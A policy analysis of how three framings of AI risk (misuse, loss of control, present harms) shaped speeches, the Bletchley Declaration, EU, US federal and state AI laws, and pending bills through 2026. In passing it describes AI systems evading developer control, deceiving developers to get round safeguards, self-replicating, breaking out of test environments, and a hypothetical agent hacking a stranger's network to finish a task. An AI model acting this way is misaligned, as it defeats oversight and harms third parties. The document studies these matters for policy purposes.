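The clearest case of uptake came on 13 September, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in full to the European Parliament, making its influence on that passage of her speech explicit. She introduced it as a recent warning from hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*).

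The statement's influence on her policies is much harder to find. She went on to praise the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and to offer to let European start-ups train their models on public supercomputers. She also proposed a global panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change. That proposal fits the statement better, but Senator Chris Coons had already suggested the climate panel as a model on 16 May, two weeks before the statement came out.

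Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a critical review of research on existential risk, cite von der Leyen's speech among their evidence that the narrative of catastrophic AI is "materializing in policy decisions". Her quoting the statement does not show that it changed any of the Commission's decisions.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in a speech on 26 October, a week before his summit, and added that people need not lose sleep over the risk. He already knew of the idea when the extinction statement was published. Six days earlier, on 24 May, he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street said afterwards that they had discussed "existential threats". All three men then signed the statement. Sunak may have taken the risk more seriously because so many scientists signed too.

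### The scope of the British summit

Sunak's government announced its summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. The timing suggests that the statement may have prompted the summit, but the announcement doesn't show how long officials had been planning it. The statement also can't explain the agenda, because it didn't mention either of the two risks the British government chose to focus on, misuse and loss of control.

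The UK government set out this choice in its guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Misuse included a "bad actor" using AI in a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control meant risks from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions. Officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to existing international bodies and national policies, but wrote that this was "not to minimise" those risks.

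The guide defined AI safety much more broadly, as the prevention of physical, psychological and economic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from an individual to the whole world. Harm from a biased hiring system would easily fall under this definition. The government thus accepted a definition close to that of the AI ethics critics, although its safety summit was mostly about other things.

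That division of labour is defensible. Countries can deal with much discrimination under their own laws, but a pathogen crosses borders, so an international meeting may be the right place to discuss it. Leaving discrimination by AI to individual countries is harder to defend than leaving most local problems to them, because a few companies sell the same models all over the world.

In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, using a word that AI companies had already adopted. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body for "frontier" models, which they defined as models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that "frontier" was a "moving-target term" that left existing models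 out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

The British definition covered models that "match or exceed" the best existing ones, which partly met Strait's objection. The rest is very close to the companies' wording, and officials acknowledged building on definitions by "civil society and corporate actors". This is better evidence that industry influenced the summit's scope than anyone has that either public letter did.

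On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated it. The signatories complained that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving a few big companies too much influence. Their examples of harm included losing a job because of an algorithm and being refused a loan because of one's identity or postcode.

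They objected partly to the guest list, so a wider agenda alone would not have satisfied them. The government had limited the summit to about 100 participants. It had also promised to use what it heard at four official events held beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK, none of which represented workers.

### Executive Order 14110

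President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the day of the open letter. The order drew on all three framings but gave them different kinds of legal force. His successor revoked it in January 2025.

The strictest part concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks:

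- making it much easier for people who are not experts to design, make or obtain CBRN weapons;
- finding and exploiting weaknesses in software for powerful cyberattacks;
- escaping human control or oversight through "deception or obfuscation".

The first two abilities in the definition concern misuse, and the third concerns loss of control. Because the definition covers what a system can do, officials could apply it without knowing the system's goals.

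Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government about their training runs for these models, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until official testing guidance was ready, those results included whether a model could help with biological weapons and whether it might replicate itself. Altman had suggested testing for self-replication in May.

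Reporting temporarily applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biden's officials gave this one kind of misuse much closer attention and made no similar exception for misalignment.

The order's civil-rights sections covered more of everyday life, and directed federal departments to address discrimination by AI in criminal justice, public benefits, housing and hiring. Most of this work consisted of reports, guidance and better coordination, not new duties for the companies that built the models. This doesn't show that Biden took discrimination less seriously, because discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, while no law required a company to tell the government that its model could help design a pathogen.

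Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive". Some people who worked on present harms thought it focused too much on how people used AI and too little on the data behind it, but this criticism did not mean that the order ignored their concerns. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections. The order and these bills are evidence that warnings about extinction did not crowd present harms out of American policy.

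The order does not mention either public letter. Its civil-rights sections built on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Its reporting rules resemble the Future of Life Institute's requests that governments track powerful models and large pools of computing power. But Altman had also told the senators that computing power was the easiest way to set a threshold, so the resemblance doesn't show whose advice the White House took.

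### Harris's speech and the Bletchley Declaration

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the summit's first day. She said that people often used "existential threats" to mean dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that these demanded action. She then applied the term to present harms. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

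Harris applied "existential", the word that divided the two sides, to the AI ethics critics' examples. Her two examples of the word's usual meaning both involved misuse, and she left out the machine with its own aims. This made it easier to ask for action on everything at once, since people could worry about a bioweapon without believing in superintelligence. But it also stretched the word a good deal. Losing health insurance can ruin or end a life, but people who use "existential" about humanity mean that nobody would be left to put things right.

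The Bletchley Declaration, endorsed on the same day by 28 countries and the European Union, did mention misalignment. It said that substantial risks might come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Bengio had paired misuse with misalignment in the Senate in July, and the British guide had done so before the summit. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and also called for work on fairness, bias, privacy and human rights.

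Like the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, the declaration could attract many backers because it committed them to very little. Governments that disagreed about much else, including those of the United States and China, could endorse a list of dangers and promise to study them together. Unlike the extinction statement, the declaration also named causes, and its mention of misalignment drove none of these governments away. This counts against the idea that campaigners can stay united only by leaving misalignment out, although diplomats are more used than campaigners to signing texts that include clauses they would not have chosen.

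The discussions at Bletchley were a little broader than the official scope. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit covered social harms along with misuse and loss of control, and one of the four roundtables on risk dealt with harm to society, including to democracy and civil rights. But in its summary as chair, the government reported that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the summit had moved long-term risks "to the forefront" of AI safety discussion.

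### Why misuse suited security agencies

Both misuse and misalignment appeared in the declaration and the American order, but governments could act on misuse much more easily. Security agencies already employed experts on terrorists, criminals and hostile states. If an AI company warned that its product might help such adversaries, the agencies would know which experts to consult. Someone warning about misalignment first had to persuade them that a new kind of adversary might come into existence.

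Misuse fitted naturally into this work, as the British government's preparations show. One of its reports before the summit drew on intelligence assessments and predicted that generative AI would make attackers more capable, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. In Washington, Blumenthal told the May hearing that he had received many classified briefings on AI as a member of the Armed Services Committee. Amodei said he had briefed several American officials on his company's biological research, all of whom "found the results disquieting".

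Governments could also use existing powers against misuse, such as restricting chip exports, prosecuting people who planned attacks and requiring companies to guard sensitive technology. Amodei's first recommendation to the Senate was to secure the supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the servers that store finished models. Export control officials could start on that immediately, but there was no comparable office for aligning AI systems.

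A model's ability to help an attacker is also easier to test than misalignment. An evaluator can ask the model about the difficult steps in making a pathogen and have a biologist grade the answers. If the model gives none of the help an attacker would need, that result is useful, though asking differently might still get the help. Misalignment is harder to test because a system with unwanted aims might behave well because someone is testing it. Evaluators therefore usually test for the abilities a runaway system would need, such as copying itself, and this is how loss of control got into the American reporting rules.

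Officials could also show tests of this kind to ministers. After the summit, the UK government told Parliament that demonstrations by its Frontier AI Taskforce had helped inform the participants. But outsiders can't easily check the conclusions officials draw from secret tests.

The security view of misuse also encouraged secrecy about the models themselves. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that participants at one Bletchley roundtable noted that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it proves dangerous, though they acknowledged that open models had benefits for transparency and research. Secrecy could still put security officials at odds with the AI ethics critics, who wanted more disclosure.

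### What else could have moved governments

The simplest rival explanation, that AI had become much better and far more famous, accounts only for when governments acted, not for which dangers they chose to address. Hawley told the May hearing that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". The pause letter was a response to the release of GPT-4, as Fortune (2023) noted that day. If GPT-4 also prompted the hearing, it might have happened without the letter. But the same model could spread bias, help criminals or make people fear its successors, so its release doesn't explain why the British chose two dangers for their summit and left out a third.

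Lobbying by companies better explains some of those choices. Company heads had met Sunak before his summit, and the British definition of frontier AI resembled theirs. But the companies disagreed. Altman asked for an agency and licences, while Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI and told the senators she did not think they needed a new agency. Marcus warned that a badly designed agency might keep out small competitors while achieving nothing. Congress created neither the agency nor the licences in 2023, so Altman's much-publicised request had less effect than he or his critics might have expected.

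Staff may also have influenced which framing the US government adopted. On 13 October, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Critics told Politico that the fellows were steering Washington to focus on distant catastrophes and to require licences that would benefit leading AI companies, some of which had links to Open Philanthropy.

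Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that the programme promoted any particular policy or kind of risk. He had also co-written the 2019 article that added structural risk to misuse and accidents, so his interest in AI risk extended beyond rogue machines. Members of Congress had long used outside fellows because they had few technical experts of their own. Politico had shown that the fellows were well placed to influence policy, but not that they had changed a bill.

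In December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft Biden's order, including its reporting requirements. RAND confirmed their involvement and described sharing expertise with policymakers as part of its purpose. This is much more direct evidence of influence on the order's wording than we have for either public letter. We still don't know whether officials adopted RAND's ideas because of its advice or asked for its advice because they already agreed.

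Experiments can separate such causes better than interviews, but few researchers have managed to run one on legislators. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, two American political scientists, ran one before ChatGPT's release and published the results in 2023. Working with The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI policy, they emailed 7,355 US state legislators about AI. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story about AI, expert information, or, as a control, a more general message. They then measured who clicked the links and who signed up for an online seminar.

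The stories and the expert information both attracted more interest from legislators than the control message, and the stories did at least as well as the expert information. This is a little surprising for such a technical subject. It suggests that a vivid account of a wrongful arrest or a runaway machine could help a campaigner get legislators' attention.

Clicks are weak evidence of how legislators will vote, though, and Schiff and Schiff did not compare misuse with misalignment. They also wrote to state legislators when few voters were asking about AI. By the summer of 2023, a US senator could hear about AI from constituents, company heads and classified briefings in the same week, so one more good story would have had much more competition for attention.

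## Which framings reached the text of laws after 2023?

By December 2026 lawmakers had written all three framings into enforceable laws, a harder test than appearing in a speech or a non-binding declaration like the one at Bletchley. Misuse and misalignment usually appeared together, in laws for a few very large developers, and mostly led to duties to write and publish safety plans and report accidents. Present harm led to the strictest rules, including outright bans in the European Union, but also to the biggest retreat, in Colorado. None of the definitions of harm in these laws mentions extinction.

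### How to code a provision

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a good law to start with because its definition of harm is short and lists causes. The state's code, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things.

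Each legal provision can be coded by who or what causes the harm it addresses: a person who intends it (misuse), an AI system doing what neither its developer nor its user wanted (misalignment), or an organisation using AI in its ordinary work (present harm).

The first item on California's list is a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. This is a misuse framing, because the model is assisting somebody who wants the weapon.

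The last item, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", belongs to the misalignment framing because the model itself must do the evading. It does not cover a thief who copies the model and runs it elsewhere, even though the developer has lost control of that copy.

The item between them is harder to code. It covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and commits a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A criminal might start the program and leave it running, which is misuse. Or a program given an innocent task might steal because that is the quickest way to finish it, which is misalignment. The definition covers both, which is probably sensible because investigators may never find out which it was. But no single code fits the item, and SB 53 as a whole is coded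 as a mixture.

The method has other weaknesses. It records what a law covers but not how much it changes, so a law that includes loss of control in a definition counts even if the only duty attached to that definition is to publish a document. It also ignores older laws, such as those on civil rights, which can still prohibit discrimination that an AI law leaves out. Another reader could code some of these measures differently, especially those on deepfake pornography. The wording of a law also cannot show who persuaded lawmakers to use it.

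| Measure | Words that define the harm | Framing | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" (social scoring) | Present harm, some misuse | Do not do it | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | "health, safety or fundamental rights" | Present harm | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep a human in charge | Originally due August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 or later |
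| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" | All three | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Misuse and misalignment | Stop if the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
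| California, SB 53 | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Misuse and misalignment | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" (legislature's version) | Misuse and misalignment | Publish and report; a ban on unreasonably risky releases dropped out | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
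| Colorado, SB 24-205 | "unlawful differential treatment or impact" | Present harm | Take reasonable care to prevent it | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No definition of discrimination | Present harm | Disclose and keep records | Takes effect 1 January 2027; a court stay in 2026 put enforcement on hold |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" | Misuse, also a present harm | Do not publish; platforms must remove | Signed May 2025; platform duty since May 2026 |

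### Two layers in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT and both public texts, and the Act's older provisions are nearly all about present harm. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a comparison of the European and American rules, lists social scoring as fully prohibited under the Act, and inferring emotions and identifying people by their bodies as partly prohibited. Social scoring, which an organisation may do without wishing to hurt anyone, means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them worse in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did.

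One of the bans only partly fits the misuse framing. It covers AI that uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and causes significant harm, but it applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company could break it without meaning to manipulate anybody.

Below its bans, the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit, education and policing. Developers of software that sorts job applicants, for example, must check its training data for bias, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the software. These duties come closest to what the AI ethics critics had asked for. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already had safety rules. It did not propose delaying the duties for the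 most capable general-purpose models.

Those duties were a later addition. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the European Union "scrambled to modify its AI Act" in 2023 to deal with generative models. Part of the result would have pleased Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, who had called in March 2023 for companies to document and disclose their training data. Every provider of a general-purpose model must now publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Publishers and artists also wanted this, because they suspected that companies were using their work without paying.

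The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The definition of systemic risk is broad enough for all three framings. It covers public health, public security and fundamental rights, so mass discrimination by a chatbot could qualify.

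One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, is more specific about causes. It repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" almost word for word, then lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and discrimination. This is the clearest case of language from 2023 reaching a law, but the wording came from a text that governments had negotiated rather than from either of the campaigners' texts.

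### What the Code of Practice specifies

Companies needed to know what assessing systemic risk meant in practice. In July 2025, independent experts working with the Commission published a Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- CBRN, which includes making it much easier for "malicious actors" to obtain or use such weapons, and also covers accidents;
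- loss of control, which may come from "misalignment with human intent or values", self-replication, deception or power-seeking;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, for example on power or water supplies;
- harmful manipulation, the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations or among important decision-makers.

Three of the four mainly concern misuse. The other uses terms from alignment research more freely than any earlier law, including "power-seeking", which only a few years before was used mostly in seminars and blog posts.

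The draft of November 2024 listed large-scale discrimination as a category of risk, but by the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a set of further risks for companies to consider. Signatories still have to look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to fundamental rights. But they can decide for themselves whether bias needs the full procedure that they must follow for bioweapons.

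That procedure is fairly demanding. The signatory describes how each harm might come about, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, runs evaluations, and may go ahead only if the result is within its limits. Its weakness is that the company sets those limits. Signing is also voluntary. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains that the code isn't part of the law, though the law recognises it as a way of showing compliance. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties and show another way that it does so.

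Meta refused to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which covers weapons and loss of control over AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, which cover training data and artists' work. This is one company's choice, but it is what AI ethics critics had predicted of the industry.

Reporting duties can also be narrower than they look. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The code names loss of control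 as a risk, but an apparent example of it can still go unreported.

### California and New York: publish and report

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 based on the advice of a working group that Newsom had convened. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by Wiener's office, describes the new version as following the group's "trust, but verify" approach. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener, in 2024.

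The law applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and may not punish whistleblowers. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is very little for a company of that size. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* calls the penalties in the American laws small, but adds that victims could still sue for damages under ordinary liability law.

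SB 53 therefore requires a developer to follow the framework it wrote itself. California can enforce a strict framework, but if the framework is vague, the law gives the state no power to demand a better one or to stop a release.

New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a CBRN weapon or through crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline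 for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

The most demanding rule in New York's RAISE Act was about catastrophe, and it was removed before the governor signed. Lawmakers therefore did not simply protect rules about catastrophe and sacrifice rules about discrimination, as Colorado's case alone might suggest. Like Colorado's duty of care, the New York rule was one a company could break by selling an unsafe product, even if all its paperwork was in order.

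DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws that imposed duties on frontier developers as of June 2026. CSIS saw "an emerging consensus" around published safety frameworks. Publishing them suits people who disagree about the danger, because someone worried about bioterrorism and someone worried about AI escaping human control can read the same document. It also suits companies, since the biggest ones were already publishing similar frameworks.

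### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the most ambitious American law to adopt the present-harms framing. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, age, disability or other protected traits. Because the definition included impact, a lender whose software turned down too many disabled applicants could be at fault even if nobody had intended it. A law against misuse would miss this kind of harm.

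Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The legislature then delayed it from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and CFO Dive reported that the company called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. Musk, who owned xAI, had signed the pause letter, which demanded that government step in.

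In May 2026 the legislature gave in and passed SB 26-189, which replaced the original law before it took effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described broad support from both parties. The new law dropped the duty of care and the required risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Morrison Foerster (2026) lists all the deletions). CFO Dive reported that it "scraps all references to algorithmic discrimination".

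Colorado's AI law still requires companies to tell people when AI plays a part in important decisions about them, and to keep records. A rejected applicant may therefore learn that a program was involved, which is useful if they plan to sue under older discrimination law. But the AI law no longer requires companies to check the program for bias beforehand. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

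The new law was due to start on 1 January 2027, but its enforcement was in doubt. According to LawFuel, a court stay covered both the old law and the new one until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI did not have to file that request until the state had finished writing its detailed rules.

The number of businesses that Colorado's SB 24-205 would have affected explains its failure at least as well as its framing does. SB 53 applies to a few of the richest companies in the world. SB 24-205 would have applied to employers, banks, landlords, hospitals and schools across the state, all of which could complain to a local politician about the cost. Critics said that its duties would stifle innovation, and they would have said the same about equally broad duties to prevent cyberattacks. However, the present-harms framing tends to produce broad laws, and its advocates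 can't easily choose a narrower target, because ordinary organisations do most of the harm it describes.

### A federal crime

Congress had passed very little about AI by December 2025, when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent. It covers real photographs as well as "digital forgeries", which a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". Websites and apps that host users' posts must take such pictures down within 48 hours of a valid request.

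This counts as misuse under the table's definitions, because someone makes and publishes the picture on purpose. It also counts as present harm. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna included it among the harms that opened their 2023 case against extinction talk, and Kamala Harris used it as an example in London. The overlap probably helped the bill, because legislators could punish offenders and help existing victims without taking a position on superintelligence or on whether a hiring program is fair.

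The Act also shows what the critics disliked about the misuse framing. It places duties on the person who publishes the picture and the platform that hosts it, but none on the company whose image generator produced it. A victim can get a picture removed, and the culprit can go to prison for up to two years if the victim is an adult, but the law gives the developer no new reason to make its software refuse to produce such pictures.

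Of the enacted American measures in the table, this one comes closest to banning a harm outright. The laws on CBRN weapons and loss of control instead require companies to describe what they are doing to prevent those harms.

### What left the institutes' remits

Public bodies can change direction faster than laws can. On his first day in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which included measures reflecting all three framings. Companies no longer had to report on powerful models, and departments no longer had instructions to tackle discrimination by AI. Biden's officials had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so the reporting requirement ended with the order. Three days later Trump signed a new order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

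The British government changed the remit of its AI Safety Institute the following month and renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The new remit clearly prioritised misuse over present harm. The institute also kept working on misalignment. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and it continued to study whether people could lose control of advanced systems.

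In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list did not include loss of control. WIRED had reported in March that new instructions to the institute's outside partners dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The organisations that had asked for a broad view of AI safety in 2024 had lost, and the AI safety advocates whose influence they feared had gained little. Misuse by criminals and foreign enemies was the main framing that survived.

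American officials had spent months dismissing the risks of AI to national security. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the government's shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. By early June Trump had signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). By December the government was in effect approving new models before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

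Neither public text from 2023 can have caused this change by itself, since the same officials had access to both while they were dismissing the danger. A machine that could break into computers seems to have persuaded them, and security agencies already understood that danger. But such executive policy is as fragile as Biden's order was, because the same president or another one can quickly withdraw it.

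### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Three newer or revised proposals were still pending in December.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Central requirement | Who tests the models | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Published plans, audits and incident reports, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised bill |
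| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | Independent organisations | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

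The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June 2026. The draft included a study of content moderation and a requirement to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper also found provisions on fraud, whistleblowers and data centres' energy use. Seven weeks later the two sponsors took out the parts on frontier models, rewrote them and introduced them as a separate bill, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presented as a national standard for "catastrophic risk". The separate bill dealt with misuse and loss of control. Layoffs stayed in the draft, though other committees may still take them up.

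Much of the bill's wording comes from California. BillTrack50's summary gives the same threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and the same causes: help with weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight, and evading control. The bill also repeats some of California's exceptions, such as the one for information that people could find elsewhere.

The differences are small, but they favour people worried about misalignment. In California a developer must report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July text in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "Loss of control of such model" without that condition, so a company would have to report an escaped system even if it had hurt nobody. The official summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), explains that reportable incidents also include a model deceiving its developer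 to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

California's list also appeared in a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Politico's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of harm, on much the same scale as in SB 53, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". In SB 53 the list determines what a company must write about, whereas in Anthropic's draft it would have limited when the government could act. The government could not have blocked a model for causing enormous harm in some other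 way, such as by entrenching discrimination.

Schiff's speeches emphasise misalignment much more than a licensing law has to. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote that he had heard about "the existential threat to humankind" for years, and that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". His announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by the Targeted News Service on 3 December, promised oversight of the most dangerous AI. But an official could refuse a licence over bioweapons or over bias, so which framing the law serves will depend on what the evaluators test for.

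The SAFE AI Act is the closest Congress has come to what the pause letter requested, though it would create a standing power to slow AI development rather than a six-month halt. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development and systems that improve themselves. It would let CAISI, whose remit in 2025 was mostly misuse, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim thought was far too long.

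The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such actions are central to the misalignment framing. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to find bugs in its own software, and the agent breaks into a stranger's network to finish the job. A law against misuse would have nobody to punish, because nobody ordered the break-in. Under the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the developer would owe the stranger compensation.

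The case of a jailbroken chatbot is less clear. If a terrorist tricks it into explaining how to grow a pathogen, the terrorist intended the answer but the developer did not. Whether that counts as an unintended action depends on whose intention matters and whether an answer is an action. The companies' lawyers will want "unintended" and "action" defined before a vote.

The sponsors mixed the framings. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that the industry was policing itself although its models had begun to "break out of test environments" and attack other firms. In 2023 a model escaping from its developer was a forecast, and AI ethics critics could call it science fiction. Three years later Jacobs described it as something that had happened and blamed the company, as those critics had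 always wanted legislators to do. Blaming the company leads naturally to liability, which a developer could not escape by showing that its engineers had meant well.

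## When have the rival groups backed the same cause since 2023?

Between the summer of 2023 and December 2026, AI safety advocates and AI ethics critics were clearly on the same side in one big campaign, against a federal bar on state AI laws. They had little in common in that fight beyond a shared opponent. Three other campaigns attracted surprising supporters, including an actors' union, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon and the chief scientists of rival AI companies, but hardly any prominent AI ethics critics.

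| Campaign | Cause of danger in the text | AI ethics critics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Mostly misuse, plus crimes by a model with little human oversight | No leading critic among its main backers | Passed, then vetoed |
| Opposition to a federal bar on state AI laws (2025) | No shared text | Joined | The Senate removed the bar by 99 votes to 1 |
| Superintelligence Statement (October 2025) | None, but its preamble lists many dangers | None among the names its organisers promoted | No government adopted it |
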